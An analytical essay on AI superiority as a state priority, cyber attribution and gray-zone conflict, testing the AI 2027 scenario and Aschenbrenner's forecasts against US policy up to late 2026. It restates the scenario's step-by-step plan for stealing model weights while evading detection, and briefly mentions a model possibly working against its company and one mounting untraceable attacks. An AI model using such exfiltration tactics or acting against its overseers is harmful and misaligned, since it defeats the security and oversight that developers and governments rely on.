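# AI superiority as a state priority, and gray-zone conflict when the attacker is uncertain

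## What is predicted, and what attribution and gray-zone conflict mean

In writing on national security, AI superiority means a lead in AI capability, or in its military use, large enough to give one state an advantage that its rivals cannot soon offset. Forecasts and policy papers repeatedly make two predictions about it. The first is that governments will treat control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a central goal of national security. The second is that AI will make covert attacks cheaper and harder to trace, so that rival states fight below the threshold of war and may strike back at the wrong party. Much of the dispute over covert attacks concerns attribution, the work of establishing who is behind an attack. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) gives an account of attribution that later writers on cyber conflict often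 cite.

### Two predictions and the link between them

Either prediction could come true without the other. Governments might compete openly for the best models, with subsidies and export controls, while better network monitoring makes intruders easier to catch. Or AI might let criminals and spies launch cheap, hard-to-trace attacks even if no government cares much about owning the best model. The prediction about covert attacks could also be only partly right. Attacks could become cheaper without becoming harder to trace, or a government that cannot identify its attacker might do nothing.

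*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, starts from the premise that deterrence depends on traceability, because an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. Satellites that detect missile launches, together with nuclear forensics, make it hard to carry out a nuclear attack anonymously. AI could help produce weapons with no such signature, such as sophisticated cyber attacks or biological agents that take effect long after release. It could also flood an investigation with disinformation about the culprit. The paper offers no data on how likely these possibilities are.

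The value that leaders put on a lead in AI connects the two predictions. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains this with a simple model of two states. The leader can race ahead or sign an agreement that keeps the sides roughly equal. The other state, which in the model never catches up, can try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the trailing state loses by attacking and can accept second place. If some threshold of capability brings a decisive advantage all at once, waiting may leave it worse off than attacking would. The paper also describes a case in between, in which AI has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields. Its example is cybersecurity, where a lead is also a means of attack.

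They do not claim to know which case holds, which matters less to the argument than what leaders believe. A government that expects to have time to respond has little reason to strike early. Generous and colleagues likewise suggest that if a lead of several months gave a massive advantage, it could provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

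The two-state model does not distinguish open from covert attack, but the difference affects a state's choice because sabotage by an unidentified attacker carries less risk of retaliation than a missile strike. Theft would also let the trailing state copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model itself, which neither attacking nor waiting would allow. So the more a lead in AI seems worth, the more reason rivals have to spy on, steal from or covertly sabotage one another. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would deliberately use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

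### The gray zone

Analysts place such acts in the gray zone, meaning hostile action between states that stays below the threshold likely to bring an armed response. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), written to give US intelligence agencies a common vocabulary, locates the zone between peaceful relations, such as diplomacy and trade, and armed conflict. It defines a gray-zone campaign as the use of coercion or subversion by a state, or someone working for it, against another state for a political or security goal. The attacker knowingly breaks international norms or exploits their absence, seeks a material effect or a real change in the political status quo, and intends to keep both its own action and the response short of sustained combat.

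Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fits this description. Rid and Buchanan recount that the code stressed the machines' components over months if not years until they broke down. Researchers discovered the main version in July 2010 and later found that the earliest had been in circulation since November 2005. Iran lost equipment from a programme it valued highly, no government took responsibility, and no war followed.

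According to the National Intelligence Council, states use indirect means against rivals to avoid a major war and heavy penalties, to hinder a response by blurring the line between peacetime and wartime operations, and to control escalation. A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or draws in more parties. Escalation is inadvertent when one side misreads an act that the other did not mean as a step up. A defender of the gray-zone concept writing in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, adds that ambitious states often depend on world trade, which open aggression would put at risk. Lancaster University's *Into the Grey* notes that Western powers have long used similar practices, and that strong states also like tools that are cheap, deniable and do little harm to their reputation.

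A deniable operation is not always secret. In a covert operation, the sponsor hides its identity or keeps a plausible denial ready, though it may well expect the victim to notice the damage. The US law that ordered the lexicon, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, also defines a "deniable adversary operation", in which the adversary wants the United States to detect the act and work out who did it, but then denies it to limit the response. Such an attacker wants to send a message, which perfect anonymity would prevent. Any effect of AI on traceability therefore matters most when the attacker wants to stay unknown.

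One critic, also writing in War on the Rocks, argues that the gray-zone concept merely repackages older ideas about how states pursue their aims under constraint. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) warns that the term would be useless for analysis if it covered everything short of conventional war. The National Intelligence Council accepts that the practice is old, citing Chinese and Greek theorists of the fifth century BCE, and dates the term's popularity to the 2010s.

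The Council also expected gray-zone campaigns to increase in the coming years, because norms are eroding, new domains are opening and authoritarian leaders see little risk. So a rise in such campaigns would not on its own confirm the prediction about AI. Confirming it would require evidence that AI made an attack cheaper or helped hide the attacker.

### From traces to an accusation

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, although it is commonly seen as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The work usually starts in the same place, but investigators reduce uncertainty on several levels at once, and a finding at one level can send them back to another.

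Investigators search the victim's machines for indicators of compromise, such as an internet address that the intruder used, the digital signature of a known malicious file, or a pattern of behaviour familiar from earlier intrusions. They also ask how the intruder got in and what he was looking for. The code of one operation, revealed in 2014, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which are more likely to interest an intelligence service than a thief.

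Investigators next examine the infrastructure. Attackers need servers to launch intrusions and send commands, and they often reuse servers to save money, which links one operation to another. The hosting company may have registration records for a rented server, and a server the attacker owns may reveal a location. A hijacked computer leads investigators only to its owner, who is unaware that it was used.

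Shared code can also link operations, but only if few people have it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet also wrote Duqu, a later piece of malware, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available.

Attackers' habits can also help identify them. When the US Department of Justice indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army in May 2014, it noted that their malware connected to its control servers for instructions during Shanghai business hours, and that the operators switched those servers off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Language settings, slang and typing errors can help too. When the same tools, servers and habits recur across intrusions, analysts attribute the intrusions to one threat group, an organised team that often serves a state. The recurring combination is the group's operational fingerprint. Companies differ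 on where one group ends and another begins. Rid and Buchanan also concede that working hours and language are easy to fake. An attacker who plants such clues to make an operation look like someone else's work is running a false flag.

Digital traces rarely show who gave the order, so investigators also use other sources. In 1998 US officials discovered a large set of intrusions, later known as Moonlight Maze, into the Pentagon, NASA, universities and defence contractors. Military investigators combined the forensic data with intercepted communications and human sources, and checked past overhead images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. Those sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private researchers can sometimes make substantial progress without such sources. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike traced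 one hacker's online handle to a photo album, where details in the pictures led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. But Rid and Buchanan think that only states can trace the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

The last step is a political decision. A government decides how much to spend on an inquiry, largely according to the damage done. It also decides when the evidence is good enough to act on and whether to name anyone. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, described the Shamoon attack, which had disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. A few paragraphs later in the same speech, he mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, although he had offered no evidence of a link. The 2014 indictment went much further by naming officers and six victims and giving dates of theft, but prosecutors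 still published little of the forensic evidence.

Uncertainty tends to grow along this path, since investigators can use log files to establish how an intruder entered but not why. Rid and Buchanan illustrate the danger with a hypothetical in which Saudi investigators find that a handful of Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia carried out the Shamoon attack. Prejudice might lead the investigators to assume that Iran had ordered it, whatever the evidence. They would then accuse the wrong state despite having correctly identified the attackers, and AI would have played no part in the error.

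Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is limited by the investigators' skills and resources, the attacker's care, and the time available. Time matters most directly for escalation, because political events in a serious crisis may move faster than the investigation. They are still optimistic overall, because attackers reliably make mistakes and a single one may be enough to identify them. Their public evidence comes mostly from company reports on operations that analysts had already uncovered, so it is good evidence that attribution can succeed but a poor guide to how often it fails. Egloff later reached a similar judgement in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, finding that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity in cyberspace now has a known author.

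### Technical, political and legal attribution

Attribution can mean any of three conclusions, each needing different support. Technical attribution identifies the machines and people that carried out an attack. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone, openly or in private. Legal attribution establishes that a state is responsible under international law.

A government can be right about the technical facts and still have no legal case. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites the rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, that a state is responsible for the operations of its own organs. The manual's commentary cautions that an origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" that the state carried out the operation, because an outsider may have hijacked the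 server. States can also delegate intrusions to private hackers, which makes it harder to hold the sponsor accountable, according to *Honing Cyber Attribution*. Even an indictment such as the one in 2014 charges individuals with crimes under domestic law, which is separate from a state's responsibility to other states.

Governments can assign political blame before there is proof that outsiders can check. They often base their accusations on intelligence they will not share, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*, so doubts about the findings persist. In a crisis, the accusing government may be sure of its case while its allies are not.

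*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes asking three separate questions about operations that an AI system initiates: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others.

### Four ways AI might change attribution

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) takes Rid and Buchanan's clues and argues that AI could weaken most of them in the short term, while granting that defenders will get better monitoring and, in time, new methods of analysis. Across the literature, four possible changes stand out:

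- More attackers with high skill. Stuxnet's sophistication narrowed the list of suspects to a few governments, and that clue loses its value if many others can do comparable work.
- Shared tools that erase differences of style. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers' techniques will converge as they adopt AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.
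- Speed. Agents can act across many systems at a pace that leaves investigators, and the governments waiting for their findings, less time.
- Agents that act without an order. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) includes cases in which no operator intends the harm, so that investigators who trace the agent to its owner still find nobody who decided on an attack.

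## The AI 2027 scenario and earlier forecasts of a state-led race

The prediction that states will compete for the best AI models is easier to test if it includes dates. The most detailed dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It runs from mid-2025 through 2027 and ends with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped and restarted it many times before they found a version plausible.

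AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its models, named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, to do AI research, which produces better models that speed up the research further. By August 2027 OpenBrain's models make its research 25 times as fast, while DeepCent's models make its research 10 times as fast, so OpenBrain's lead of a few months keeps growing. Both governments conclude that small differences in AI capability will soon mean large differences in military power.

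### From a Pentagon contract to plans for air strikes

In the AI 2027 scenario, the US Department of Defense quietly starts contracting OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research in late 2026. In February 2027 the company shows Agent-2 to officials, who care most about its hacking ability. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The President considers nationalising the company but decides against it because his tech industry advisers argue that this would ruin what makes it productive. He adds security requirements to the contract instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by co-author Scott Alexander, compares the result to the government's relationship with a defence contractor.

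In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026, and its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary orders AI companies to share information, and over the next year the best researchers join one group under DeepCent. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence agencies also plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, and they succeed in February 2027.

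The President answers the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already disconnected much of its computing from outside networks. Both countries also reposition military forces around Taiwan. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expects each side to hide its sabotage at first, because an undiscovered bug can delay a rival for weeks or months, and to care less about hiding it later. He estimates that US attacks slow Chinese AI research by 3% in April 2027 and by 40% in December, while Chinese attacks never slow OpenBrain by more than 5%.

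In the scenario, the White House asks the Pentagon in August 2027 to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also sounds out US diplomats about arms control, without success. The story later splits into two endings, and both include these events.

### How the thieves get the weights, and how Washington knows who they are

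In AI 2027, the Chinese intelligence agencies expect only one chance to steal OpenBrain's model weights, because the company will notice a theft and tighten its security. So they must choose between stealing Agent-1 in 2026 and waiting for a better model. By the time they act, they have had spies inside OpenBrain for years.

An appendix to the scenario describes the theft step by step:

- An insider with administrator credentials, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the attackers control of 25 servers running copies of Agent-2.
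- They copy a different 4% of the weights from each server, about 100 gigabytes at a time.
- They hold each transfer below 1 gigabyte per second to avoid a conspicuous spike, in a data centre that can send out about 100 gigabytes per second. Every fragment leaves in under five minutes.
- The fragments travel in encrypted form through several channels that disguise their route. The attackers have also stolen the key, so they can decrypt the files in China.

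The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. AI 2027 gives the file size as 2.5 terabytes, but it describes the model as having 5 trillion parameters at half precision, which would take up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The larger file would add only a few minutes per server at the same speed, so the plan depends much more on the insider than on the file size.

In AI 2027, an AI agent that monitors OpenBrain's network notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the signs of a "nation-state-level operation are unmistakable", and from then on everyone treats China as the culprit. The scenario never explains how anyone rules out another state. Russia is trying to steal the same model at the time, and an operation of this quality would fit either country. US intelligence might have sources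 in Beijing, but the scenario does not mention any.

Dean asked security specialists about detection. Ten participants in a January 2025 workshop session estimated a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. He raised that figure somewhat for the scenario because he expected officials to be paying closer attention by then. The question covered only whether the government would notice the theft, not whether it could identify the thief.

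So *AI 2027* mainly concerns the first prediction, that states will fight over the best models. Its covert attacks become steadily more capable, but no state retaliates against the wrong country. Untraceable attacks come up only in November 2027, in the darker of the two endings, as something Agent-5 could carry out against China.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted a larger role for the state in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

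He gives two main reasons. First, according to the chapter summaries reproduced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and China is still in the race. Second, he thinks no startup can handle such a technology. He finds it "an insane proposition" that Washington would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco startup, and he draws a comparison with the atomic bomb.

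Kokotajlo and colleagues share the military reasoning but expect a slower and more reluctant state. In their scenario, US officials worry that a takeover would slow OpenBrain down, so they tighten control in steps, first after seeing Agent-2's hacking abilities and again after the theft. They don't set up a joint committee to oversee the company until October 2027, by which time they also fear that it has become too powerful and that its model may be working against it. China's leaders step in because, with far fewer chips than the United States, they can compete only by pooling what they have. According to Dean, they also fear American sabotage.

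Companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service by themselves, which gives governments another reason to get involved. Dean uses a five-level security scale developed by RAND, a US research organisation. At the highest level, a developer can withstand a top-priority operation with about 1,000 staff and a budget of up to $1 billion, run by one of the world's most capable states. In a poll at an AI security workshop in November 2024, 17 of 27 respondents agreed that no company would reach that level unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.

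Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that Aschenbrenner has since made the essay the investment thesis of a hedge fund that now holds $1.5 billion, which gives him a financial stake in its predictions. If Washington does start a superintelligence project by 2028, part of the reason may be that officials read his prediction of one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy paper on how to set up such a project, credits the essay with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence into the mainstream, and notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended one.

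### What the authors' grading covers

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, compared the scenario's first chapters with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The organisation raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

A pace of 100% would mean that events had kept up with the scenario, and 50% that they had moved half as fast. The graders calculated a pace for each prediction that contained a number, then combined the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated an average of all 15. That method gives a mean of 75%, which matches the July revision only by coincidence, since the two were calculated differently.

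The accuracy of the predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They assessed their own predictions, but published each one with its result so that others could check them.

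None of this tests the geopolitical chain, because the grading covers only the chapters on mid-2025 and late 2025, and every step of the chain comes later. One result bears on it indirectly. AI 2027 depicted OpenBrain as 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors, but the authors now put the lead among the top US companies at 0 to 2 months. A smaller lead makes it harder for Washington to pick one company to back, and it gives a thief who fails at one company others to try.

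The grading also makes the chain's dates less certain. If political events depend on how capable AI is, slower progress should delay them too. The table stretches the time between publication in April 2025 and each event to match the slower progress. This is a rough calculation, and politics may not follow capability that closely.

| Step in the story | Original date | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
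|---|---|---|---|
| China begins to pool its AI research | Mid-2026 | Late 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Pentagon contracts OpenBrain | Late 2026 | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| China steals the weights; US cyberattacks follow | February 2027 | September 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Both sides consider physical attacks | August 2027 | May 2028 | Late 2028 |

### The chain against events up to October 2026

The US government began drawing closer to AI companies earlier than in the scenario. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government did not choose a single company to back, and by early October 2026 it had neither nationalised a developer nor launched the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted. In the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's dated forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and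 energy than on politics. He points to commercial deals and looser export controls, which do not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

China has shown no public sign of merging its AI companies, which still release competing models, many with open weights. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government could arrange for companies to share ideas without outsiders noticing. But the scenario has Chinese companies sharing weights and dividing up work among their data centres by the end of 2026. Dean also expects DeepCent to be able to protect its weights from major criminal groups by then, which would have little point if anyone could download the model. This part of the forecast looks behind schedule or wrong on the original dates, though it is not yet due on the stretched ones.

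No company or government has publicly reported that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since Dean's respondents gave slightly less than even odds that the US government would notice one within a month. In the November 2024 poll, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, and only two disagreed. People who attend a workshop on AI security may be more worried than most, and 2030 is a much later deadline than February 2027. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US labs. Even if that is true, China may not have taken any weights.

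American companies have publicly accused Chinese developers of copying models through their outputs. The technique, called distillation, requires no break-in. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model through its ordinary interface and trains a new model on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models.

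Distillation gives the copier much less than stealing the weights would. RAND describes weights as the core of a model's intelligence and capabilities, the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief can run the stolen model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keep using it after the victim has closed every account. A copier needs its own model and enough computing power to train it, and the result imitates the original only in the areas that the questions covered. Distillation also works only on models that the copier can query. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so DeepCent could not have distilled it.

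The difference also affects attribution. A company that suspects distillation may be able to identify a rival firm from its own records of accounts, payments and questions, but those records are less likely to show whether a government ordered the copying. The accusations therefore support the general idea that Chinese developers want what American ones have built, but do not confirm the forecast that a state would steal the weights.

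Rivals can also steal the methods behind a model. According to a separate RAND study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such insights are hard to secure because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Dean measures a month's most important insights as 10 kilobytes of text and counts the loss of a tenth of that as a successful theft. He suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important ones. In the scenario, a spy keeps passing such secrets to Beijing until August 2027, months after OpenBrain has secured its weights. The theft of memorized secrets would leave investigators even less evidence than the transfer of Agent-2.

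AI 2027 does not predict American cyberattacks or plans for physical strikes until 2027, even on its original dates, and the cyberattacks also depend on the theft. Events so far therefore cannot show whether either prediction is right.

### Five likely steps can make an unlikely story

The main objection to *AI 2027* is that a vivid story makes a long chain of events feel more likely than it is. Readers who find each step believable tend to believe the whole, although each added step makes the whole less likely. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the error of judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts.

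If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% per step, it is about 59%. Requiring each step to happen in a particular month would lower the chance further.

The chance of the whole chain is 17% if each step has a 70% chance once the earlier steps have happened. Suppose instead that 70% is the chance of each step without knowing whether the others have happened. If a theft makes retaliation much more likely, the five steps will tend to happen together or not at all, and the chance of the whole chain will be higher than 17%, though it cannot exceed 70%, the chance of any one step.

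Participants in Dean's January 2025 poll gave a 46.9% chance that a theft would be discovered within a month. They gave a 32.8% chance that the US government, on finding out that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, would urgently raise security to the highest level within six months. Multiplied together, these figures suggest only about a 15% chance that both would follow a theft. Dean accounted for the second answer by allowing 12 months for the security work in the scenario.

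AI 2027 does not claim that events will unfold exactly as it describes. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He says that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities is still valuable, even if each one is unlikely. AI 2027 describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, and says that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. It also invites readers to write their own branches from the point where they think the story first goes wrong.

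This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't help readers decide how much to believe this one. Readers would do better to judge its steps separately. Governments could draw closer to AI companies even if nobody steals a model, whereas American retaliation for a theft requires one. The detail that Lifland defends also makes mistakes easier to find. He and his co-authors described the theft so closely that readers can see they never explained how Washington knew China was responsible.

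## What the United States and China have done so far

Most of the political events in *AI 2027* are not yet due, but the first prediction is also a claim about how governments behave today. If control of frontier models is becoming a central goal of national security, four things should show it:

- Strategy. A government's highest documents should rank AI superiority above most other goals instead of merely mentioning it.
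- Money. Spending on AI should grow much faster than other spending, and the legislature should have approved it.
- Sacrifice. Leaders should accept losses elsewhere, for example in trade or in relations with a rival, to gain or keep a lead in AI.
- Control. The state should take a growing say in who builds, uses and exports the best models.

Some of these measures are stronger evidence than others of what leaders want. A government gives up almost nothing by announcing a goal, and a budget request is little more than an announcement until lawmakers approve it. The evidence is stronger when a government gives up something valuable for the sake of AI.

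### What Washington has put in writing

In the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the White House promises to choose among goals. It lists AI under the last of five "core, vital national interests", which is for American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to lead the world. AI is not among the five priorities that follow: ending mass migration, protecting rights and liberties, shifting defence costs to allies, making peace deals, and economic security. The White House calls border security "the primary element of national security".

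The chapter on Asia gives AI more military importance, listing it with quantum computing, autonomous systems, and undersea, space and nuclear technology among the fields that will decide the future of military power. In the same chapter, the White House says Taiwan is worth defending partly because it dominates chipmaking, but mostly because of its position in the western Pacific, which is not the main reason readers of *AI 2027* might expect.

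President Trump went further in June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order to the security agencies. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is close to a definition of AI superiority. But a memorandum about AI naturally stresses AI, and this one does not rank the goal against other priorities, such as trade or border security.

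In it, Trump gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. He told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. He also told agencies to help "willing" companies protect their technology, including against distillation, by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and securing data centres. Accepting that help remains voluntary, although most respondents in Dean's 2024 poll doubted that companies would reach the highest level of security without legal pressure.

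The most concrete orders come from the Pentagon. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, on January 9, 2026. He called military AI a race and gave these instructions, among others:

- Start seven "pace-setting projects" and demonstrate each to its users within six months. One develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another gives AI models to all three million civilian and military staff.
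- Put new models into service within 30 days of their public release, and make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.
- Write "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers cannot impose limits of their own.
- Set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not laid down in law.
- Review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

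Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its operators intend. So, at least in writing, he is willing to accept less reliable systems to move faster.

Yet he wants to extend a lead in the military use of AI, and he does not order anyone to build a frontier model. His 30-day limit starts only when a company releases a model to the public, so a soldier might get it a few weeks later than an ordinary subscriber. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, by contrast, the government runs the project that builds the model.

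### Money requested and money approved

One budget line seems to strongly support the first prediction. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other unmanned systems, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much.

Much of the increase comes from how the Pentagon now organises its budget. An official told Task & Purpose that the request combines "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance and training, so it includes activities that would otherwise be listed elsewhere. The total for drones and defences against them is a better guide to growth. That total is $75 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026), about three times the 2026 level according to ExecutiveGov.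 Even this figure does not measure spending on AI, since a drone can fly with a human pilot and very little software.

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. This request fits the prediction better than the drone request does, because a government with its own data centres depends less on companies to run its models. Together, the infrastructure and the $53.6 billion for drones would make up about 7% of the $1.45 trillion defence request.

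Congress may never provide most of this money. The bulk of the autonomy group's funding depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, has said Congress is out of time to use reconciliation, according to a news item published alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

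In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill, which moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. It gives the autonomy group an additional $3 billion, which is 13 times what the group received the year before but a small fraction of the request. The committee's *Defense, 2027* allots $47.2 billion to buying more munitions and speeding up their production. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds that steady annual increases will achieve more than "one-time infusions of cash alone". The final amounts were still unsettled when the bill came out, and Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators' $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* gives December 11 as the deadline for avoiding a government shutdown.

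Defence budgets also leave out most American investment in frontier models, which comes from private companies. Hegseth's strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" they are spending. A modest public budget may therefore mean that officials expect to buy what these companies have paid to develop, rather than that they consider AI unimportant.

### Chips for China

Export policy is a better test of what Washington will give up to stay ahead in AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which has cost American companies revenue and strained relations with Beijing. A government that put its lead in AI first would keep those restrictions tight even when they got in the way of a trade deal.

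The Trump administration has loosened some export controls on China. In November 2025, after Trump met Xi Jinping, it suspended the "affiliates rule" for a year. According to MeriTalk, this rule had extended export restrictions to Chinese entities at least half owned by companies on a US blacklist. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than the H20, the cut-down chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review.

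Supporters of the sales say that selling chips to China helps the United States stay ahead, because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and earns Nvidia money for research. Critics reply that the chips provide computing power, which Chinese developers lack most. Either way, the policy is hard to reconcile with the all-out race that *AI 2027* describes.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or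 another listed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the combined power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips, far more than the limit allows without a licence.

The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that starts serving such a customer after delivery needs permission, and those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion, although companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their purchases.

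The circumstances make it hard to tell how much Washington was prepared to give up. Trump left to meet Xi on the day the rule came out, and bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings. The Commerce Department was also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If Trump is right, officials let the suspected diversion continue to protect a trade truce. House Democrats have since asked for records of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

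The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. The Diffusion Rule included a control on exporting model weights, so the United States dropped that control on the same day that it tightened controls on the chips used to produce frontier models.

### Control over models and companies

Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30. The episode suggests that the government can limit a company's most capable products within days, without owning the company or waiting for a new law.

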